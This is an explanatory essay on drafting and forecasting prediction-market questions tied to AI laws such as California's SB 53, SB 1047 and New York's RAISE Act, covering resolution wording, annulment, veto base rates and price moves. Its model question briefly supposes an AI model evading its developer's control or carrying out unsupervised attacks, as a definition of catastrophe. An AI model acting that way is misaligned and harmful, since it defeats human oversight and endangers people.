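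No wording protects a question from a legal change that affects the platform itself. In June 2026 a Michigan court issued a temporary restraining order against Kalshi, which then adopted an emergency rule to liquidate certain contracts involving Michigan residents. The CFTC, Kalshi's federal regulator, suspended the rule in its *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) and directed Kalshi to fulfill the open trades.

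### Was TikTok banned?

The best-documented dispute about a law's status concerns TikTok. In 2024 Congress made it illegal for American companies to serve the app unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The law was due to take effect on January 19, 2025. Polymarket users had bet almost $120 million on whether the US would ban TikTok before May, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors rebel over prediction market’s call on TikTok closure in US*.

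TikTok shut itself down on Saturday evening and came back on Sunday, after Trump, who was about to take office, promised an order protecting the companies that kept it online. UMA's voters settled the question as Yes. Some of them argued that the law had taken effect on Sunday and that enforcement was irrelevant, since jaywalking is still illegal where the police ignore it. Traders who had bet on No replied that a ban nobody enforced hadn't "gone into effect", and started a petition.

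Yes was probably the better reading, because the law applied from Sunday and TikTok was missing from Apple's and Google's app stores. The blackout alone didn't show that a ban was in effect, since it began before the law applied. The losing traders still had a reasonable complaint, because "gone into effect" can mean that a law is binding or that it is having an effect.

The next version of the question separated these meanings. Struct's *TikTok banned again before May* reproduces that version's rules, which required a ban to become "legally enforceable for any amount of time" between January 22 and April 30. If Trump's order delaying enforcement expired while TikTok still didn't comply, the answer would be Yes even if the government took no action.

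A related question in Struct's *Will Trump save TikTok in first week* counted an order from Trump delaying the ban "even if its implementation is immediately halted or delayed by judicial or other actions". Writers of questions about AI laws can borrow both clauses. Colorado's agreement not to enforce its AI Act against xAI could have caused the same argument if the act had taken effect during the lawsuit.

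### A model question

The following draft uses a fixed copy of SB 53's definition, with small changes. It could run on any of the four platforms.

> Will a single AI incident involving a weapon, an unsupervised attack or crime, or loss of control kill or seriously injure more than 50 people before 2029? The question resolves Yes if, after it opens and before January 1, 2029 (UTC), an AI model materially contributes to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" in a single incident in which the model (a) gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; (b) with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or (c) evades the control of its developer or user. This definition comes from California's SB 53 (Chapter 138, Statutes of 2025)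 as it stood on September 29, 2025, reworded to describe an event instead of a risk, but only the text printed here decides the answer. A model materially contributes if there would probably have been 50 or fewer victims without it. An injury is serious if it keeps the victim in a hospital for at least one night. Attacks on separate targets are separate incidents. Information that people could already get in similar form from a source other than an AI model doesn't count as help, and operations by any government's armed forces, police or intelligence services don't count. The findings of a court or an official investigation, even one that another agency has taken over, are enough to establish the number of victims and the model's role. If there are no such findings by June 30, 2029, matching reports from two news organizations that each did their own reporting are enough. If none of these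 sources establishes such an incident by that date, the question resolves No. If equally reliable sources contradict each other on a point that decides the answer, the platform annuls the question. The wording and dates stay the same, and incidents still count, even if a governor or president vetoes the bill the wording came from, SB 53 is amended or replaced, federal law preempts it, a court suspends it or strikes it down, or any legal duty is delayed.

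The draft leaves out SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations because developers may not publish how much computing they used. The question is therefore broader than the statute and would count 60 deaths caused by a model below the threshold. The draft also replaces SB 53's exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government with one for all government operations, because an administrator might otherwise have to decide whether a military strike was lawful.

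Clause 3 settles what counts as a "serious injury" by requiring an overnight hospital stay. In the earlier example of a factory accident that kills 30 people and breaks the arms of 25 others, the total passes 50 only if at least 21 of the injured stay in a hospital overnight. This test is crude because hospitals differ in whom they admit, but checking it is easier than agreeing on how bad a broken arm is.

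Clause 1 makes most of clause 6 unnecessary, but the list is still useful. A trader who reads that a court has suspended SB 53 will look for the word "court" and, if it is missing, may argue that the writer never considered court suspensions.

Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, and deciding what an AI model contributed to a disaster could take much longer. Metaculus makes exceptions for important questions and can assign those to a Resolution Council, a person or group named in the criteria who decides the answer.

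### Testing it against a one-line version

Many people would find this version easier to read than the draft: "Will AI cause a catastrophe, as defined in California's AI law, before 2029?"

Suppose the attack on the power grid from the earlier examples happens in June 2028 and kills 70 people. A federal investigation finds that an unsupervised AI agent carried it out and that the attack would have failed without the model. The table shows how both questions resolve if one legal event happens before the attack. For the veto, suppose instead that both questions opened in September 2025, while SB 53 was awaiting the governor's signature, and that clause 1 cites the bill's final text.

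| Legal event | Model question | One-line question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Yes | Probably Yes, if "California's AI law" means SB 53 |
| The governor vetoes SB 53 | Yes | Probably annulled, because there is no such law |
| An amendment raises the threshold to 100 | Yes | Yes under the old text, No under the new one |
| A new law replaces SB 53 and defines "severe harm" instead | Yes | Unclear whether the new term counts |
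| The legislature suspends SB 53's duties until 2030 | Yes | Probably Yes, though some traders will say the law isn't in effect |
| Congress preempts SB 53 | Yes | Probably Yes, since the definition is still in the code, but open to dispute |
| A court stays SB 53 | Yes | The same dispute as over TikTok |

The one-line question is ambiguous even if the law doesn't change, because California has several AI laws and SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" but not "catastrophe."

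A draft that resolves Yes in every row might be too lenient, so another case to test is an attack that kills 40 people after the legislature has lowered the threshold to 25. The model question resolves No. The one-line question resolves Yes under a live reading, which applies the new threshold, and No under a fixed reading, which applies the original one.

The model question can still fail for reasons unrelated to the law. If the 70 people die but investigators can't tell whether the agent acted alone or a hacker directed it, the second item in clause 2 may never have an answer. Under clause 5, the question then resolves No, or is annulled if equally reliable sources contradict each other.

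### When the law changes under an open question

Most questions don't have such clauses, so if the law changes, their writers have to deal with it after people have forecast. Suppose a question that opened in January 2026 says only "as defined in SB 53". In September 2027 the governor signs an amendment that raises the threshold from 50 to 100 on January 1, 2028.

The writer should first save the old definition, with its date and chapter number, and post it where forecasters will see it. For a pending bill, the writer should likewise record which version was current when the question opened. Otherwise people who read the question in 2028 will find only the new definition on the legislature's website and may not realize it changed.

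Next, the writer or the platform should announce which text applies and why. Metaculus discourages changes to open questions and typically notes them in the question's body and comments. Polymarket puts clarifications at the top of the rules. Polymarket Guide's *Structure* reports that when Polymarket needs more time, it usually announces when it will decide. A fixed time is fairer to traders who can't watch the page all day.

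In the example, the question writer should announce which text applies before January 1. Until then, both readings give the same answer for any incident, so nobody knows which forecasters the choice will help. If the writer waits until an attack has killed 70 people, the choice will decide which forecasters win. Annulling the question is then usually fairer, unless the original criteria clearly support one reading.

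Forecasters can help by pointing out problems while a question is open. Metaculus administrators require stronger evidence for problems first raised after a question has closed.

Somebody should resolve or annul a question once its answer is clear, but for some questions about SB 1047, nobody did so for more than a year. On Manifold, moderators can resolve an obvious case if the creator hasn't bet, commented or made a market in two weeks. If the creator is active, the moderators leave a comment and wait a day. Anyone who notices an overdue question can ask the moderators to resolve it.

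A question shouldn't resolve until the legal event is final. If the criteria count an override, for example, a veto doesn't settle the question until the time to override it has passed. On Polymarket, anyone who proposes a resolution too early loses a bond, typically $750. Metaculus can correct a mistaken resolution later, but forecasters may have stopped updating by then.

If people still want to forecast the underlying harm, the writer can copy the definition into a new question and link to that question from the old one. Rewriting the old question would apply new criteria to forecasts people made under the old ones.

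## Forecasting when the cited law may change

Few open questions about AI laws have clauses like those in the model question, so forecasters usually have to account for possible changes to the law themselves. They can list what might happen to the law, estimate how likely each outcome is, and estimate the chance of Yes under each one.

### Splitting the forecast

Suppose a question is whether an AI incident before 2030 will meet a state's definition of catastrophic risk, including any amendments to it. The definition requires more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A forecaster estimates a 10% chance of an incident that large and a 4% chance of one with more than 100 victims. The legislature might raise the threshold to 100, and Congress might preempt the law.

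| What happens to the law | Probability | Chance of Yes in that case | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It stays unchanged | 55% | 10% | 5.5% |
| The legislature narrows it | 30% | 4% | 1.2% |
| Congress preempts it | 15% | Depends on the criteria | |

If the criteria treat preemption as a No, the last row adds nothing to the forecast, which is 6.7%. If preemption annuls the question, only the other 85% of cases count, so the forecast is 0.067 / 0.85, or about 7.9%. If the criteria fix the threshold at its original value, neither change affects the resolution, and the forecast is 10%.

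A forecaster with a single view of AI would therefore enter 6.7%, 7.9% or 10%, depending on the question's detailed rules. Someone who saw these numbers on three websites could easily conclude that forecasters disagree about the danger.

The 10% figure is based on the assumption that the law doesn't affect how often AI hurts people. If preemption ended some useful safety duties and raised the chance of an incident to 12%, the forecast with a fixed reference would be 10.3%.

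The order of events can matter too. If preemption would come about halfway through the period, and the platform resolves the question as soon as someone confirms an incident, an incident in the first half would still count. The chance in the last row is then about 5%, which raises the 6.7% to about 7.5%.

For a rare harm, the legal probabilities often affect the forecast less than the effort people put into estimating them would suggest. Doubling the chance of preemption to 30%, and shrinking the other two rows in proportion, lowers the forecast only from 6.7% to 5.5%, while doubling the chance of harm doubles it. A forecaster who can't decide whether the chance of harm is 2% or 20% won't gain much from studying committee calendars. The legal probabilities matter more for questions about official reports, because a change in the law can stop the reports altogether.

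### Disasters that rewrite the definition

Disasters prompt legislation, but the calculation for annulment assumed that preemption is equally likely with or without one. Suppose instead that the legislature has a 60% chance of replacing the law if a disaster happens and a 10% chance if none does, that replacement annuls the question, and that the chance of a disaster is still 10%.

| | Law stays, question counts | Law replaced, question annulled | Total |
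| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disaster | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| No disaster | 81% | 9% | 90% |
| Total | 85% | 15% | 100% |

The overall chance of annulment is still 15%. Only 4 of the remaining 85 percentage points are Yes, so the forecast with the best expected score is 4.7% (4/85). It would be 10% if replacement of the law were unrelated to disasters. Forecasters who enter 4.7% are forecasting correctly, but anyone who reads it as an estimate of the danger will underestimate the danger by more than half.

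This problem is worse if the legislature changes the cited law before the platform resolves the question. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act in less than seven weeks, but the official commission on the attacks didn't publish its report until July 2004. A question that requires official findings could lose its definition long before anyone confirms the disaster, while one that allows matching news reports might resolve within days.

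This selection can also raise the forecast. Several quiet years might persuade Congress that state laws on AI disasters are unnecessary. If replacement has a 20% chance without a disaster and no chance after one, annulment removes only cases that would have resolved No. The forecast among the remaining cases rises from 10% to 0.10 / 0.82, or about 12%.

Questions that follow the cited law as amended, and have no annulment rule, are probably less affected by changes to it. Just after 70 people have died, legislators are more likely to lower the law's threshold than to raise it, and the question would still resolve Yes under a lower threshold.

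### Annulled questions and track records

Forecasters build a reputation on their scores, and selection distorts those too. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with Yes as 1 and No as 0. Lower is better. Take 100 independent questions with the probabilities in the last table. Ana gives every one 10%, which is exactly the chance of a disaster, and Ben gives every one 3%. If disasters and annulments come at their expected rates, these are their average scores:

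| | All 100 questions | Only the 85 that count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana (10%) | 0.090 | 0.048 |
| Ben (3%) | 0.095 | 0.045 |

Ana is better at forecasting disasters, but Ben has the better score. Ana also looks like an alarmist, since only four of her 85 scored forecasts came true. Ben may have worked out that annulment would remove most of the disasters from the scoring, in which case he deserves his win, but he would have the same score if he simply thought AI was safe.

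Real records are much shorter. A forecaster might have 15 questions about AI disasters, only one of which resolved Yes, and annulling that one removes most of the evidence about how well they judge rare events.

Forecasters also get no credit for foreseeing the legal change if the question is annulled. If the question instead resolves No when the law is preempted, a forecaster who greatly underestimated the danger still scores well when Congress acts. It is therefore hard to compare a forecaster from a site that defaults to No with one from a site that annuls, even if both answered questions about the same law.

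A site can partly correct for annulled questions by publishing their number next to each score. Anyone comparing forecasters can also score those questions under their original definitions if the facts are known. For example, they can check whether a disaster met a definition that was later repealed, but they can't check what a vetoed bill would have done.

### Newsom's veto rate and SB 1047

An obvious estimate of the probability of a veto is the base rate, the share of all bills that the governor vetoes. According to Capitol Weekly's *Some stats on 2025 gubernatorial bill actions* (2025), Newsom vetoed 189 of 1,206 bills (15.7%) in 2024 and 123 of 917 (13.4%) in 2025. The average over the past decade was 15%.

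Traders thought a veto of SB 1047 was far more likely than 15.7%. On September 20, 2024, nine days before the decision, Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* (2024) stood at 77% for a veto, 17% for a signature and 6% for the bill becoming law unsigned. To move from 15.7% to 77%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 18 times as likely to appear before a veto as before a signature.

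Newsom's overall veto rate of 15.7% is a poor starting point for forecasting whether he will veto a contested bill, because most bills that reach a governor attract almost no interest. Suppose 60 of the 1,206 bills were as contested as SB 1047 and he vetoed half of them. The other 159 vetoes would then fall on 1,146 bills, a rate of 13.9%. The overall rate is therefore compatible with even odds of a veto for a contested bill. The published figures don't separate contested bills from the rest.

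The veto rate also partly reflects California's finances. CalMatters (2024) found that Newsom cited the budget in about 40% of that year's vetoes, when the state had to close a $56 billion shortfall over two years. The budget was not the main issue in the fight over SB 1047. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* describes intense pressure from the industry and prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi.

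Large majorities did little to protect bills from a veto. CalMatters (2024) counted 170 vetoed bills that had passed both houses by more than two-thirds. One was another of Wiener's bills, on companies that negotiate drug prices, which had passed 70–0 and 38–2. A third Wiener bill would have made new cars warn drivers who speed. A trader on Manifold's *Will California require cars to warn drivers for excessive speeding?* (2024) reasoned from Newsom's veto rate of about 15% that this bill would probably pass, but Newsom vetoed it. These cases stand out because they ended in vetoes, so they can't be used to estimate the veto rate for contested bills, but they show that the general rate can mislead.

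The base rate is an excellent guide to whether a veto will be overridden. California's Legislature hasn't overridden one since 1979, even though most vetoed bills passed with enough votes to do so. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a forecaster needed little other information to predict that the veto would stand.

Prices on related questions were slightly inconsistent. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question stood at 23% that day. That question required a signature, but traders on the question about Newsom's action put the chance of him signing at only 17%. The six-point gap equals the 6% chance of the bill becoming law unsigned, so some traders may have overlooked the signature rule, though a gap of that size on a small play-money market could also be noise.

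The objections in Newsom's veto message did not reliably predict the bill he would later sign. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz didn't believe that Newsom had vetoed the bill for covering too few models, since he would have been more likely to veto a broader one.

### What happens if nobody acts

When there is a fixed deadline, forecasters know when they will get an answer and what happens if nobody acts. That default varies by jurisdiction. An unsigned bill normally becomes law in California, while New York's RAISE Act would have died without Governor Hochul's signature. In the EU, the AI Act's original dates would have applied without an amendment.

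On December 8, 2025, two Manifold questions gave the RAISE Act an 80% chance of becoming law, according to *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a post urging New Yorkers to defend the bill's text. The legislature delivered the bill to Governor Hochul the next day, giving her until about December 20 to act. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported on December 11 that she had sent back a marked-up version. By December 15, Manifold's *New York State RAISE Act becomes law?* (2025), which required only her signature by the end of the year, had fallen to 49%, but she signed the bill on December 19.

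The traders had some reason to doubt that Hochul would sign, since she had reportedly threatened a veto. But a governor who rewrites a bill is usually bargaining, and Axios listed an agreement on chapter amendments among her options. The news was a moderate reason to doubt that she would sign the bill and a very strong reason to expect its text to change.

Before the news, a forecaster could only have guessed at the law's final text. The post gives two figures for how often Hochul used chapter amendments, one bill in seven and one in three. If the chance of a signature was 80%, the bill had a 69% or 53% chance of becoming law with its text unchanged. Neither amendment rate separates corrected typos from complete rewrites. The post estimates that sorting them would take about a week, starting with 268 bills from December 2024.

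Hochul's signing memo for the RAISE Act referred to the agreed changes, so a forecaster with an open question citing the Act should have treated an amendment as nearly certain on December 19. The new casualty threshold, however, wasn't public until January.

For the EU delay, forecasts in words are easier to find than numerical probabilities. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* called the amendments "likely to be adopted" because they changed the timing of the high-risk duties but not their content. That was a sensible reason to expect adoption, but it didn't show whether adoption would come before August 2, 2026. The failed talks in April were evidence that it might not.

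On June 30, Angene (2026) still warned in *The Digital AI Omnibus* that the original dates could apply, although the Council had adopted the delay the day before. By the time Pinsent Masons' *Law delaying EU's 'high-risk' AI rules finalised* described the law as awaiting publication within days, no further political agreement was needed, and only an administrative risk of perhaps one or two percent remained. A finished deal awaiting publication is about the best signal a forecaster can get before the law is published.

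### Congress and the courts

Congress rarely faces such a deadline, which makes preemption harder to forecast. In 2025 the moratorium on state AI laws was part of a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Some traders on Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025) argued that the moratorium would be blocked by the Byrd rule, which keeps provisions with little effect on the budget out of such bills. Many insiders made the same argument, according to Obsolete, but the Senate's parliamentarian allowed the moratorium to stay in the bill.

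Counting votes worked better than relying on the Byrd rule. *Obsolete* reports that Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn had asked for the moratorium's removal in a letter that Rand Paul and Josh Hawley reportedly also signed, and that two more Republicans had expressed concerns. Four Republican votes were enough to remove it if every Democrat agreed. The count wasn't conclusive, because the majority leader might still have put the provision back in a final package of amendments, but it pointed to the right answer for the right reason. Traders who trusted the Byrd rule also got the answer right, so you can't tell from their scores that their argument had failed.

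Courts move even more slowly. State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* tracks a prediction that Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Executive Order 14365 came within two months, though it didn't ban the laws. The report describes litigation as a poor fit for predictions with a twelve-month limit. For a question that closes within a year, a final Supreme Court ruling is very unlikely, and most of the risk from courts comes from temporary orders.

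### Reading a price that moves

When a forecast about AI harm falls, people may have become less worried about AI or more worried about the law. In the invented example, suppose the forecast drops from 6.7% to 5.5%. A rise in the chance of preemption from 15% to 30% would do that. So would an 18% fall in the perceived danger. Other versions of the question would react differently:

| Version of the question | Preemption becomes more likely | Danger seems lower |
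| --- | --- | --- |
| Live reference, preemption means No | 6.7% to 5.5% | 6.7% to 5.5% |
| Live reference, preemption means annulment | Stays at 7.9% | 7.9% to 6.5% |
| Fixed reference | Stays at 10% | 10% to 8.2% |

The best way to check why a forecast changed is to ask a second question that is identical except that it cites a fixed version of the law. If the first forecast changes and the second doesn't, the cause is probably an expected change in the law. A version of the question that is annulled if the law changes works as a check only if disasters don't lead to changes in the law.

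Two similar markets covered the RAISE Act, and one of them required only that the bill be signed. The other, Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026* (2025), would count a weakened bill as the same law, but not a fundamentally different one. On December 11 its creator added that replacing the bill almost word for word with SB 53 would mean No. Within days the price of "Has become law" had fallen from 80% to 43%. The signature-only market had fallen to 49%, so fear of a veto seems to explain about 31 of the 37 points. The creator's rule explains six at most, and possibly none, since both markets were small.

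After Hochul signed the bill, the only remaining doubt was about the question's resolution rule. The creator thought the signed deal might not overlap much with the original bill. The creator sold their own shares to remove any incentive to favor one side, waited for the text, and then asked Claude and ChatGPT to compare the versions. Both chose "Has become law". The last price on Manifold before the question resolved on January 9, three weeks after Hochul signed, was 90%.

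A market creator's comment can move a price even when legislators do nothing. During the fight over the 2025 moratorium, the creator of Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* (2025) had to decide how large a financial penalty would amount to a ban. The creator said that $500 million per state wouldn't count and that $40 billion might. This comment, rather than any news from Washington, caused the price jump that day.

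Prices also fall because less time remains for a bill to pass. The price of Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* fell from 38% on November 24, 2025, to 24% on March 24, 2026. If Congress were equally likely to act on any day, 38% over the original 405 days would become about 29% over the remaining 285. That accounts for nine of the 14 points, so traders had become only slightly more skeptical. The assumption of equal daily odds is crude because Congress passes many of its big bills late in the year, and if traders expected that, the price should have fallen more slowly. On the RAISE question that needed only a signature, one trader lowered the price only because time had passed, without any news, and someone else promptly asked what had happened.

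Waiting a day or two after dramatic news helps forecasters avoid overstating its effect. When the US government labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the probability on Polymarket that the company would reach a $500 billion valuation in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Another market's estimate of the company's value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered fully.

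The date of a forecast also helps readers interpret it. An undated copy of *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025), from the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, shows 58.8% for Yes, up almost 28 points in a day. News of a deal with Governor Hochul could have caused the rise, or a few confident new forecasters could have. If the copy were dated, a reader could at least check what had happened in Albany that day.

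If a question has no twin, a separate question about the law can help. Good Judgment Open's *Before 14 November 2026, will a New York state or US federal* (2025) covers only whether a court would block any part of the RAISE Act, though it also counts a settlement that prevents enforcement. Its 50% on the day it opened looks like a starting value rather than a forecast. Once people have forecast on such a question, a reader can compare changes in its forecast with changes in the forecast on a question about harm. If the harm forecast falls on a day when the chance of a court order jumps, the law is the likelier cause. If it falls while the legal forecast stays the same, people have probably changed their minds about AI.
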